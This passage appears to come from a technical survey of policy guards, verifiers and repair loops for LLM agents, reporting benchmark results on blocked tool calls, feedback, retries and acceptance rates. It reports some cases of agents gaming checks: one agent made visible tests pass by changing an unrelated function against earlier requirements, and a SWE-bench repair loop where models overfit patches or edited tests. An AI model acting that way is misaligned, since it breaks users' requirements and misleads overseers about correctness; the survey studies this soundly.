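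Missing facts cause a similar problem. Z3 looks for some set of values that fits, so if GPT-4o extracts nothing about whether the customer has flown, the solver can assume that she has not. Two different questions are possible here:

```
permissive: can (policy ∧ facts ∧ allowed) be true?
strict:     is (policy ∧ facts ∧ ¬allowed) impossible?
```

The solver-aided guard uses a permissive check. A strict check would block the call by default until the facts proved that it was allowed.

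In the evaluation, GPT-4.1 attempted all 50 airline tasks four times. Without the guard, about half of its calls that changed the database were invalid. The guard reduced this share to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes, and overall task success improved only slightly. Results became more consistent. Requiring success on all four attempts instead of one lowered the success rate by 26% with the guard, compared with 40% without it. These figures may overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers found some of the faulty formulas by running the same benchmark.

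### Needless blocks

The drop in correct changes could come from false rejections, or from agents that failed to recover after a justified block. Reddy and colleagues separate these causes more clearly by auditing each guard. They count a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the blocked call. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed each guard from the set of five.

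| Guard | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success without it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Fixed number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The cancellation guard never blocked a legitimate call, while the baggage guard was wrong 40 times out of 42. Both are short deterministic programs, so the fault lies in how the baggage rule was encoded. Even so, a set of four guards that excluded the basic economy guard raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has replicated that result.

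*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran ToolGuard's released guards on all 50 airline tasks and found needless blocks. In 26 of these tasks, the agent has to make a permitted change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 of the 26 in all four attempts without guards, but only 5 with them. Kang and colleagues were testing ToolGuard as a rival to their own method, but the result is consistent with the weakness in ToolGuard's original evaluation, which used only tasks with a forbidden request.

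### Where coverage is lost

A guard compiled from a policy cannot cover a constraint that the policy omits. Written rules can also be lost at several points between the policy document and the blocked call. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these losses. Its compiler builds rules from a fixed vocabulary of conditions and checks each rule for structural faults before using it.

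Some rules are lost when a written policy is translated into checks. In Zwerdling and colleagues' study, the model with the best overall score found only 77% of the policy passages that applied to each tool. NOMOS cut violations in the retail tasks from 30.8% of database changes to 6.9%, leaving 40 violations. Of these, 21 involved two rules that the compiler had never encoded, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Another 5 involved a missing rule about looking up an order first.

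An instruction can also be turned into a rule that defeats its purpose. NOMOS's language model turned an instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no tool could have run. A check of the tool list caught this fault. In the telecom tasks, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. This rule's structure was sound, so the researchers found the fault only by replaying the rule on old conversations, where it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

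**Some actions have no guard.** NOMOS had a confirmation rule but did not attach it to the tool that changes a customer's address. This omission accounts for 13 more of the 40 retail violations. The solver-aided method does not check calls to any tool its designers listed as always allowed. None of these guards can stop an agent from promising a refund in conversation, since a promise is not a tool call. They also can't detect a call that the policy requires but the agent never makes.

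When a guard lacks a fact it needs, the outcome depends on how the rule is phrased. In NOMOS, a precondition such as "the customer has confirmed" blocks the call until the fact is on record. A prohibition such as "the ticket is basic economy" blocks the call only if the fact is on record, so a missing fact lets the call through. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation. Reddy and colleagues' guards also let the call through if the guard program crashes.

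*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass the check at every step and still break the policy as a whole. For example, two refunds might each fall below the approval limit but together exceed it. A guard that examines one call at a time would permit both unless it kept a running total.

Telecom support raises a different problem, because much of the work happens before the agent changes anything. The agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and verify the result, in that order. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that 54.0% of the telecom policy's requirements depend on order, compared with 4.7% for the airline policy and 3.6% for the retail policy. A guard on database changes never runs if the agent skips a diagnosis and never proposes a change.

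The measured violation rate may also miss violations. Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand to avoid grading NOMOS with its own. An audit found that this set missed some retail violations, and adding two rules raised the measured rate with NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour was the same. On the airline tasks, the rate under the hand-written rules fell from 66.3% without guards to 2.6% with them. The agent also made fewer changes with guards, 116 instead of 353. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, so the drop in violations did not come with fewer completed tasks, though a gain of that size could be chance.

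### Whether a guard needs the whole conversation

PolicyGuard uses a second language model as the guard instead of compiled rules. Before each database change, this model reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist that another model generated for that tool. It marks each item as met or unmet, then either allows the call or blocks it with advice on what to do next.

Kang and colleagues argue that a guard needs the conversation because an identical call can be right or wrong depending on what came before it. A booking that the customer has confirmed looks the same as one that she has not. They give this a mathematical form. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p the probability that the call complies given both. For a guard that sees only A and estimates this probability, the lowest achievable average squared error is:

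E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

Here, E is an average and Var is variance. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the uncertainty added by leaving the history out, and it is zero only if the history makes no difference to whether a given call complies.

This argument is sound for a guard that has access only to the call, but it is less clear how much of the policy it affects. Kang and colleagues classify 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements as depending on the dialogue or on earlier database reads. By their labels, however, 10 of the 29, such as whether the customer has already flown, need only a database read. A guard with database access can check those without the conversation, which leaves 19 of the 43 requirements (44%) that need the dialogue.

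The PolicyGuard paper also overstates its contrast with earlier methods. It lists both ToolGuard and the solver-aided method as using only the call's arguments, but ToolGuard's published design includes chat history, and the solver-aided method extracts facts from the conversation. In *PolicyGuide*, the same researchers acknowledge that both can use conversation history. The criticism may still apply to the ToolGuard code they tested, which they report gave its guards no access to the chat.

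The main results use the share of airline tasks that the agent completed in four attempts out of four.

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | Model guard with policy and conversation | PolicyGuard, which adds the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

The model guard gained only 2 points for each agent when it saw just the conversation and the policy. Most of the improvement came with the checklist, although its benefit over the simpler guard is statistically clear only for GPT-5.4. The full version correctly handled every attempt at the 24 tasks that required a refusal, but it made little difference to tasks that required a change.

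GPT-5.4 with the simpler guard succeeded in 26% of attempts at tasks requiring a change, but in none of 104 attempts when the guard could not see the customer's and agent's messages. This result looks more favourable to the argument, but the guard was still instructed to enforce the whole policy, including confirmations it could no longer see. The result shows that a guard should not enforce a rule without the evidence for it, but leaves open whether a guard limited to rules it can check in the database would also fail.

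Code can also check part of the dialogue. NOMOS records each confirmation in the customer's messages and lets it authorize only one change. This rule produced 61% of NOMOS's blocks in the airline tasks. It can't check whether the agent properly listed the details before the customer agreed, because that requires understanding the text. The rule is also strict. If one confirmation may cover several announced changes, the violation rate without guards drops from 66.3% to 36.8%.

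A model that reads everything also makes errors. PolicyGuard once rejected a customer's clear agreement to the changes and the payment because the reply was more than the single word "yes". It also approved a payment on the agent's unsupported claim that a gift card held enough money, and only the payment tool's own check stopped it. An audit found that its checklist included 34 of the 43 requirements accurately, included 8 partially, and omitted one, which forbids changing cabins after the customer has flown part of the trip. The full policy was still in the model's prompt, so it could have applied that rule without the checklist.

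PolicyGuard, which reads the conversation only when the agent proposes a database change, barely helped on the telecom tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 19.3% of them in all four attempts without a guard and 20.2% with PolicyGuard. PolicyGuide, which runs its verifier before the agent responds to each customer message and tracks progress through a workflow compiled from the policy, reached 61.4%. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the same verifier reached 67.5% with the workflow but only 35.0% with the policy text in its place, though it read the conversation equally often in both versions. The verifier therefore needed an explicit representation of which duty came next, in addition to the evidence in the conversation.

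PolicyGuide is better at advising an agent than at blocking it. After it intercepts an unauthorised change, it stops intercepting until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the advice and repeats the call can make the change.

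## How a rejected attempt is repaired

After a rejection, the agent's next attempt can succeed for several reasons. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second attempt may be right by chance. Being told that the first attempt failed may prompt the agent to work more carefully. If the wrapper also reports what failed, the agent can change that part. A designer who wants better repairs needs to know how much each reason contributes, because only the last depends on how much detail the verifier can provide about the failure.

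### The resampling control

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of producing an acceptable itinerary on each independent attempt. With four attempts, the chance that at least one is acceptable is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ ≈ 59%

A wrapper that allowed four attempts would almost triple the pass rate even with blank feedback, provided the verifier accepted good itineraries. To measure what feedback adds, an experiment needs a resampling control, in which the wrapper rejects the same work and allows the same number of attempts but gives the agent no message about the failure.

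*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) included such a control. The agents gathered figures with tools and reported a total. One check recomputed the total from the tool results, and another tested whether the agent had made every required call. Dubey returned each of 55 failed runs to the last step where the agent gathered facts and let it continue from there. Dubey ran each condition three times.

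| What the agent received | Failed runs recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling control) | 16% | 14.7 |
| An instruction to re-check its work | 36% | 5.8 |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% | 6.4 |
| The finding, with its values | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Resampling alone recovers 16%, so without this control a reader would wrongly credit the whole 45% to feedback. The instruction to re-check, which hints at a problem without describing it, adds 20 points, and naming the failed check adds another 9. This split is uncertain because only the 45% result differs clearly from resampling after Dubey corrects for five comparisons.

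Supplying the values did not help further, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. The agent already had the figures it needed, so it may only have needed a reason to recheck them. Retrying also helped little when the fault lay outside the agent. In a smaller test with broken tools, a retry fetched the same broken result.

Repairing an attempt with feedback does not always work better than resampling. A repair prompt usually contains the failed attempt, which can lead the model to repeat the same mistake. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) found that a correct diagnosis could improve the repair of a failed formal proof, but none of the feedback they tested had a demonstrable advantage over starting afresh, even over 64 attempts with equal token budgets. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that blind resampling outperformed self-repair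 in small code models.

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model that writes lists of rules for controlling a system. In grid-world test cases, the rules passed verification about 14 percentage points more often with feedback from the verifier than with independent restarts, given the same limit on attempts. Developers therefore have to measure whether an explanation is worth sending for each kind of task.

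### Telling the agent what it could do instead

Ray and Goyal tested which details of a failure matter by running their harness, VeriHarness, on 50 small games from TextWorld, a text adventure generator. Each game has three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. The model writes a plan of up to four commands, the game executes it from the beginning, and the plan succeeds only if it wins the game.

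In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the command to open it failed. The wrapper could describe this failure in four ways. The original error message indicated only that the command was not admissible at that point. A second version gave the command's text and its position in the plan. The other two also listed up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted, one in prose and the other as labelled fields. With the labelled list, the model revised its plan so that it took the spork from the chest, and it won the game.

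Every version could make up to four model calls. The table gives the number of games, out of 50, won on the first call and within all four.

| Feedback after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, first call → four calls | Llama-3.1-8B, first call → four calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 8 → 14 | 6 → 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 11 → 18 | 8 → 9 |
| The same plus allowed commands, in prose | 9 → 35 | 6 → 29 |
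| The same plus allowed commands, as labelled fields | 9 → 36 | 7 → 29 |

Giving the location alone made almost no difference. Qwen recovered 7 of the 39 games it had lost on the first call, compared with 6 of 42 with the original message. When the allowed commands were given in prose, it recovered 26 of 41. Labelled fields had no clear advantage in games won, though Qwen used somewhat fewer calls with them.

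Extra attempts did not help as the list did. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight won no additional games for either model with the original message. However, in most of these runs the models always chose the most likely next word, so the experiment had little random variation and no resampling control. Every version of the message told the model that it had failed. The results therefore show the value of different details in the message, but they don't isolate the effect of another draw or of a bare rejection.

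In Dubey's experiment, naming the failed check helped, but also giving the answer brought no further improvement. In TextWorld, telling the models which command had failed did not help unless they were also told which commands the game would accept. This is probably because Dubey's agents already had the information they needed, whereas the TextWorld models did not know what the game would accept after their first command and had to guess at a replacement.

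### Feedback about constraints the verifier represents

VeriHarness can list allowed commands because the game engine stores the rules and the current state. In any other task, a verifier needs similar information to suggest alternatives. With access to hotel prices, the budget check in the trip example could list rooms that would bring the total under $1,500. But the list might include the hotel with four steps at its entrance, and presenting that hotel as an allowed alternative could even make the agent more likely to book it.

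Ray and Goyal also gave the Qwen model 15 short programming tasks, each with one visible test and a full hidden test suite for the final grade. All 15 first answers passed the visible test, so the wrapper never sent feedback, though one answer failed the hidden suite. The four forms of feedback differ only after a rejection, so the result was the same 14 correct answers under all four.

### What a bare rejection is worth

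Often a wrapper can report only that something went wrong. Cuadron and Gupta measured the value of that message with BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains drawn from 140 open-source Python projects. In each chain, a coding agent carries out 20 consecutive requests, each building on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check both the new behaviour and the behaviour established by earlier requests. The chain is complete if the repository passes them at the end.

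Across ten agents, the average success rate was 95% on single requests and 51% on chains. Some drop is expected, since 20 independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time. Results on individual requests are better evidence that mistakes build up. After one unnoticed mistake, the next request failed 18 percentage points more often on average, partly because requests after a mistake tended to be harder. But when agents attempted the same requests starting from the developers' own code, they failed 9 to 19 points less often.

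The researchers then ran the chains again with a minimal repair step. Whenever one of the first 19 requests left tests failing, the agent received that request again in a new conversation, with a message that external verification had failed. It had one chance to fix the code. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and was statistically clear for seven of the ten agents.

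The verdicts came from the hidden tests, so they were as accurate as the benchmark's grading. The same message should help less in a real wrapper with a weaker verifier. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the message from that of the extra attempt. In one control, a fresh conversation without the message did not help, but the agent in that control moved on to the next request instead of retrying the failed one.

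Further experiments compared the bare rejection with a message that named the failing tests. Repair rates depended heavily on whether the agent kept the conversation in which it had made the mistake. Five models that kept it repaired between 29% and 45% of their mistakes after one bare rejection. The two models with published results for a fresh conversation repaired 13% and 17%.

| Model and setting | Bare message, one round | Failing tests named, one round | Bare message, repeated |
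|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 30.0% | 46.4% | 53.9% after eight rounds |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 29.5% | 46.8% | 58.7% after eight rounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fresh conversation | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% after four rounds |
| GPT-6.1, fresh conversation | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% after four rounds |

When the agent still had the conversation, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three bare rejections. In a fresh conversation, naming them once helped more than four bare rejections. The agent had lost its record of the work, so the names probably gave it more information.

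### Repairs that break correct work

The repair step in BOBA-Bench also caused regressions, meaning that the agent broke behaviour that had worked before. The share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points for every agent, and the increase was statistically clear for four. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the increase to the fresh conversation, in which the agent has to work out what the code does before fixing it. With more informative feedback, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 changed more code and so caused more regressions. They broke a protected test in about 12% of rounds when told which tests had failed, compared with 7% and 5% respectively after a bare message.

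A false rejection can lead an agent to break correct work. When researchers rejected correct submissions at random, agents that kept their conversation broke the work in less than 2% of cases. When agents started a fresh conversation and one in ten correct submissions was rejected, the figure was 3.5% to 11.4%, depending on the model.

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) studied how repeated revision can damage a correct program. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fix 30 short Python functions and forced it to keep revising even when its program was already correct. In the 150 runs where the model received detailed, up-to-date test results, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. The share that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 85.3%, so counting any success along the way would have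 shown an improvement.

Gao and colleagues describe the trade-off with a short equation. Let q be the share of programs that are correct, α the chance that a revision fixes a wrong one, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more revision changes q by:

(1 − q)α − qβ

Revising every program does harm on average when q, the share already correct, exceeds α/(α + β). The percentages above imply that the second revision fixed 4 of 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of 123 correct ones, so α was about 0.15 and β about 0.21. At those rates, the threshold is about 41%. A wrapper avoids this harm if its verifier is accurate enough that only wrong programs are sent back.

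**Feedback can also describe an outdated version of the program.** In another experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the model programs known to be correct, along with a failure report from an earlier, faulty version. The report's inputs and expected outputs were accurate, but the current program no longer had that failure. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, broke 34 of 135 programs after receiving the outdated report, compared with 4 after receiving current results. One program encrypted text by shifting each letter four places. In all five runs, the smaller model changed the shift back to the earlier, incorrect value of 12.

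The outdated content caused only part of the damage. Neutral text of the same length led the larger model to break 17 of the 135 programs, so a long prompt asking for a revision was enough to cause some needless edits. A wrapper can rule out mismatched reports by recording which version of the code each test result belongs to and discarding results for any version but the current one.

An outdated check can mislead an agent in a similar way. In one BOBA-Bench chain, Claude Fable 5 had to add a function that formats lists. It ran the project's visible tests, found two failures in a separate function that formats dictionaries, and made the tests pass by adding a colon to that function's output. Those tests predated the chain, and earlier requests had explicitly asked for output without the colon, so the repair broke two accepted requirements.

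### Deciding when to stop

Whether further revision helps depends on the rule that ends the loop. Gao and colleagues applied different stopping rules to the same 900 recorded runs, which covered several kinds of feedback. For each rule, they accepted the first version that satisfied it. "Separate tests" are tests the coding model never saw.

| Stopping rule | Runs accepted | Accepted programs that were wrong | Runs that ended with a correct, accepted program |
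|---|---|---|---|
| The coding model declares its work correct | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| It does so and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| A larger model approves the program | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| Separate tests pass | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% |
| The larger model approves, separate tests pass and the feedback was current | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

Adding the visible tests sharply reduced false acceptances. It also increased the number of correct results, because the loop continued when the model would have stopped on a wrong program. The last rule was too strict. It accepted no wrong programs, but it rejected about half of the programs that would have passed the separate tests.

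The zeros come from only 30 tasks, so the rule's true error rate could be as high as 9.5%. The separate tests and the final grading tests also came from the same collection, so they probably missed many of the same errors.

A wrapper can also keep the last version that passed and discard any revision that fails. Gao and colleagues tested this guarded loop in new runs with Qwen2.5-7B. Of 135 programs that were correct at the start, the ordinary loop left 13 broken, while the guarded loop broke none. Of 135 that were wrong at the start, the guarded loop repaired 93, compared with 100 for the ordinary loop. The guarded loop ended with a correct, accepted program in 211 of 270 runs, compared with 219 for the ordinary loop. In trials on 24 bugs from real projects, agents finished so few repairs that the researchers could not tell whether similar safeguards helped.

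### How unreliable reviewers can still raise scores

When no tests are available, a wrapper may have to rely on another model's judgement. In a demanding test of this in BOBA-Bench, ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one by the same agent for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

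The reviewers could write and run tests, and their tests exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews. Seven of the reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of those by other models.

This seems hard to square with Zhang and colleagues' finding that independent critics raised coding scores. But Cuadron and Gupta measured the accuracy of verdicts, while Zhang and colleagues measured how many tasks agents completed after acting on a review. Let w be the share of work that is wrong, d the share of wrong work that the reviewer rejects, and r the share of those rejections that lead to a successful repair. Let f be the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects, and b the share of those rejections after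 which the agent breaks the work. The change in the success rate is:

wdr − (1 − w)fb

GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of wrong implementations and 58% of correct ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Suppose agents repair 30% of the wrong work it rejects and break 2% of the correct work it rejects, roughly as they did in BOBA-Bench when they kept their conversation. If 45% of the work is wrong, as on Zhang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate rises by about 7 points. If only 5% is wrong, as with single BOBA-Bench requests, the success rate falls by about 0.2 points. This calculation combines figures from different experiments and is only an illustration, but it shows that a reviewer close to chance can raise scores on hard tasks just by causing many retries, even though it cannot be trusted to decide which work is safe to accept.

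The critics in Zhang and colleagues' study also gave the agent specific findings, such as a log line on which its search pattern failed. An agent can run a counterexample like that to check the objection, so a critic that is often wrong may still be useful. The BOBA-Bench reviewers could return only a verdict, and no agent acted on their reviews.

The mistakes in BOBA-Bench may also be harder to find, since the agents' own tests had already missed many of them. For nearly every model, the most common cause of failure was a change to behaviour that the request did not mention. A critic that takes its requirements from the request is unlikely to test that behaviour.

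A failed test does not prove that the work is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specifications alone, then ran the suites on the human developers' correct code. That code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model. A wrapper that forced a repair after every failure in such a suite would often send correct work back for changes. The agent or another check should therefore first confirm that the specification requires the behavior being tested.

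## What acceptance shows when some constraints go unchecked

When the wrapper accepts a trip, it has confirmed the dates, the budget and the room, but not whether the hotel entrance is step-free. The chance that the traveller can use the trip depends on what share of the trips that pass the checks also have step-free access. Retrying produces more accepted trips, but it does not make an accepted trip more likely to be accessible.

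### The limit of retrying

Let K, which earlier named the set of checked constraints, now also stand for the event that an attempt meets all of them. Let U be the event that it meets all the unchecked ones. An attempt complies fully when both happen. Assume for now that the check of K is perfect and that each retry is an independent draw from the same agent. With up to B attempts:

```
P(accepted)        = 1 − (1 − P(K))^B
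P(fully compliant) = P(U given K) × P(accepted)
```

As B grows, the chance of acceptance approaches 1, so the chance of full compliance approaches P(U given K). That limit is 1 only if every attempt that passes the checks also meets the unchecked constraints.

Suppose half of the agent's trips pass the checks, 60% have step-free access, and the two are independent. A single attempt complies fully 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time. With up to five attempts, the wrapper accepts a trip in 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% of runs, and 0.6 × 96.9% = 58.1% of runs comply fully.

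| | Accepted | Fully compliant | Accepted but inaccessible | No trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Up to five independent attempts | 96.9% | 58.1% | 38.8% | 3.1% |
| Unlimited independent attempts | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

In the wrapper's log, the four extra attempts would raise acceptance by 46.9 percentage points, but full compliance rises by only 28.1 points. The other 18.8 points are trips that the wrapper accepts but the traveller can't use. On every attempt, the wrapper accepts 1.5 good trips for each inaccessible one. If an inaccessible booking does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a good trip does good, the wrapper should not book anything without a further check.

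The checked and unchecked constraints may also be related. A careful agent might tend to get both right, which would raise the limit. But hotels that fit a tight budget might be less accessible. If half the trips pass the checks, and 40% of those have step-free access compared with 80% of those that fail, the overall figure is still 60%. The wrapper accepts only trips that pass, so its limit falls to 40%. The trips that reach the traveller are then less likely to be accessible than the agent's unfiltered ones, even though the agent's behaviour has not changed.

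### Repairs that neglect the unchecked constraints

Repaired attempts are usually not independent draws, because the feedback influences what the agent tries next. A message about the budget, for example, pushes it toward cheaper hotels. Suppose repaired trips still pass the checks half the time, but only 40% of them have step-free access. First attempts then contribute 30 percentage points of full compliance (0.5 × 0.6), and later attempts contribute 18.8 ((0.969 − 0.5) × 0.4).

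The total, 48.8%, is still better than the 30% from one attempt. But step-free access on its own is less common, falling from 60% of the agent's first attempts to about 50% of the accepted trips.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a repair loop run on 449 software issues. For each issue, a language model wrote a patch and a test based on the issue description. If the patch failed that test, the model revised the patch, or occasionally the test, for up to 15 rounds. The final patch was then graded on hidden tests.

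| Model | First patches that passed the generated test | Of these, correct | Passed only after revision | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 179 (78%) | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 118 (67%) | 22 | 9 (41%) |

In one issue, a web page had to display stored data as JSON, a standard text format. The generated test checked only one ordinary dictionary. The revised patch displayed that dictionary correctly, but it showed a placeholder for data that could not be converted to JSON, and the hidden test required the data itself.

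The success rate may be lower after revision because the model fitted its patches too closely to one test, or because the issues that needed revision were harder to begin with. The experiment does not separate these causes. Withholding the test from the model during revision did not clearly help, since only 5 of the 18 patches that Claude then repaired were correct.

The 8 correct repairs also overstate Claude's gain. One of the 8 patches was already correct before the repair, and the loop broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was 5. The loop revised only patches that failed the generated test, so the test must have wrongly rejected these three correct patches.

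### Why a perfect check of K cannot lower full compliance

If the check of K is perfect and the wrapper leaves first attempts unchanged, the wrapper cannot reduce full compliance. A first attempt that complies fully also meets K, so the wrapper accepts it immediately. The wrapper replaces only attempts that break K, and none of those complied fully:

```
P(fully compliant with wrapper)
    = P(first attempt meets K and U)
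    + P(first attempt breaks K, and a later accepted attempt meets U)
```

The first term is the rate without the wrapper, and the second cannot be negative. This argument holds even if the attempts are not independent and no matter how badly the repairs affect U.

This result does not hold for each constraint separately, as the drop in step-free access shows. It also assumes that a failed attempt has no lasting effects, such as a paid booking, and it no longer applies if the wrapper changes the first attempt. For example, designers might list the checks in the agent's prompt, and the agent might then attend less to everything else.

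False rejections remove the guarantee because the wrapper discards some first attempts that complied fully. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, in which a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. When the agent had one attempt per issue, rejecting patches with an estimate below 50% lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct patches and the agent could not try again.

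A strict filter does less harm when the agent has more attempts. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses a threshold from a small labelled sample, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. The stricter threshold works only if a later attempt is likely to be right, but an agent may break its correct work after a false rejection, as Cuadron and Gupta measured.

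### How likely accepted work is to be correct

The same reasoning extends to a verifier that makes errors of both kinds. Let p be the chance that an attempt meets every constraint in C, t the chance that the verifier accepts such an attempt, and φ the chance that it accepts one that breaks a constraint. By Bayes' theorem:

P(correct given accepted) = tp / (tp + φ(1 − p))

A perfect check of K is a special case. In the trip example, p is 0.3 and t is 1. Of all trips, 70% break some constraint, including 20% that still pass the checks, so φ is 0.2/0.7, or 28.6%. The formula gives 60%, the same as P(U given K). A missing check therefore has the same effect on this calculation as a faulty check that lets 28.6% of bad trips through.

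Iyengar derives the corresponding result for repeated attempts. Write a = tp for the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s = tp + φ(1 − p) for the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance that the wrapper returns correct work within N independent attempts is:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

With a = 0.3, s = 0.5 and N = 5, this is again 58.1%. The ratio a/s depends on the agent but not on the number of attempts, so allowing more attempts cannot raise it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same theorem to mathematical reasoning and shows that accepted work is more likely to be wrong when the model is weaker.

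*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a verifier that reviewed 229 finished retail customer service episodes, of which 92 were correct. It rejected 83 of the 137 wrong episodes and 16 of the 92 correct ones. Of the 130 it accepted, 76 were correct, so the share of correct work rose from 40% to 58%. But those 76 are only 33% of all the episodes, so without a retry, the false rejections would leave fewer customers with a correct result. By the formula, one independent retry would raise that share to 48%.

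That prediction is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every task is equally hard and that agents don't repeat their mistakes. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, those that got stuck were rejected for the same reason on all three attempts. The study concludes that allowing five or ten attempts would have had a negligible effect.

Errors in accepted work also build up when each step depends on the last, as in BOBA-Bench. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyse chains in which a wrong step produces no later sign of trouble. To keep the same overall reliability without feedback on correctness, an agent has to repeat each step more times as the chain gets longer. With a perfect check after each step, the number of repetitions per step doesn't have to grow with the chain.

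### Resampling with imperfect verifiers

The problem is older than language model agents. According to *ComPass* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in 2015 that when automatic program repair tools produced patches that passed the available tests, most of those patches were wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this in language models that retry until they pass. They used the ordinary unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, as the verifier. They then used much larger test suites for the same problems to check whether accepted programs were correct.

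The limit on accepted work also means that a weak model can't match a strong one with any number of retries if the weak model's P(correct given accepted) is lower than the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. This was true of several models in the study when compared with GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that solutions accepted on later attempts were more often wrong. This is surprising, because each retry is a fresh draw from the same model. They explain it with two kinds of task. With their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The formulas then give:

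| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still unsolved | Correct programs among those newly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

Programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct because the easy tasks pass early, and wrong programs make up more of what the verifier accepts on the hard tasks that remain. The model itself does not get worse. With unlimited attempts, every task ends with an accepted program, and about 72% of those programs are correct. For a mixed set of tasks, this limit is the average of each task's own P(U given K). A designer who inspected only programs accepted on the first attempt would overestimate it at 84%.

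This also means a wrapper can retry too often, even if attempts are free. If a wrong accepted program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt in the table does more harm than good on average. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When they set the harm high enough, the best limit was zero.

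Their verifier never rejected correct work. They considered false rejections a smaller problem because a wrapper can keep sampling until a correct solution passes. They were unsure whether any verifier would reject every correct solution in practice. But most of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed came from agent-written verifiers that rejected every case for their task, so retrying would never have produced an accepted solution.

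Later work in mathematics supports this limit. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual grading. Both scores generally rose with more samples, but the gap between them remained.

Iyengar measured how far real retries depart from independence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on one mathematics benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

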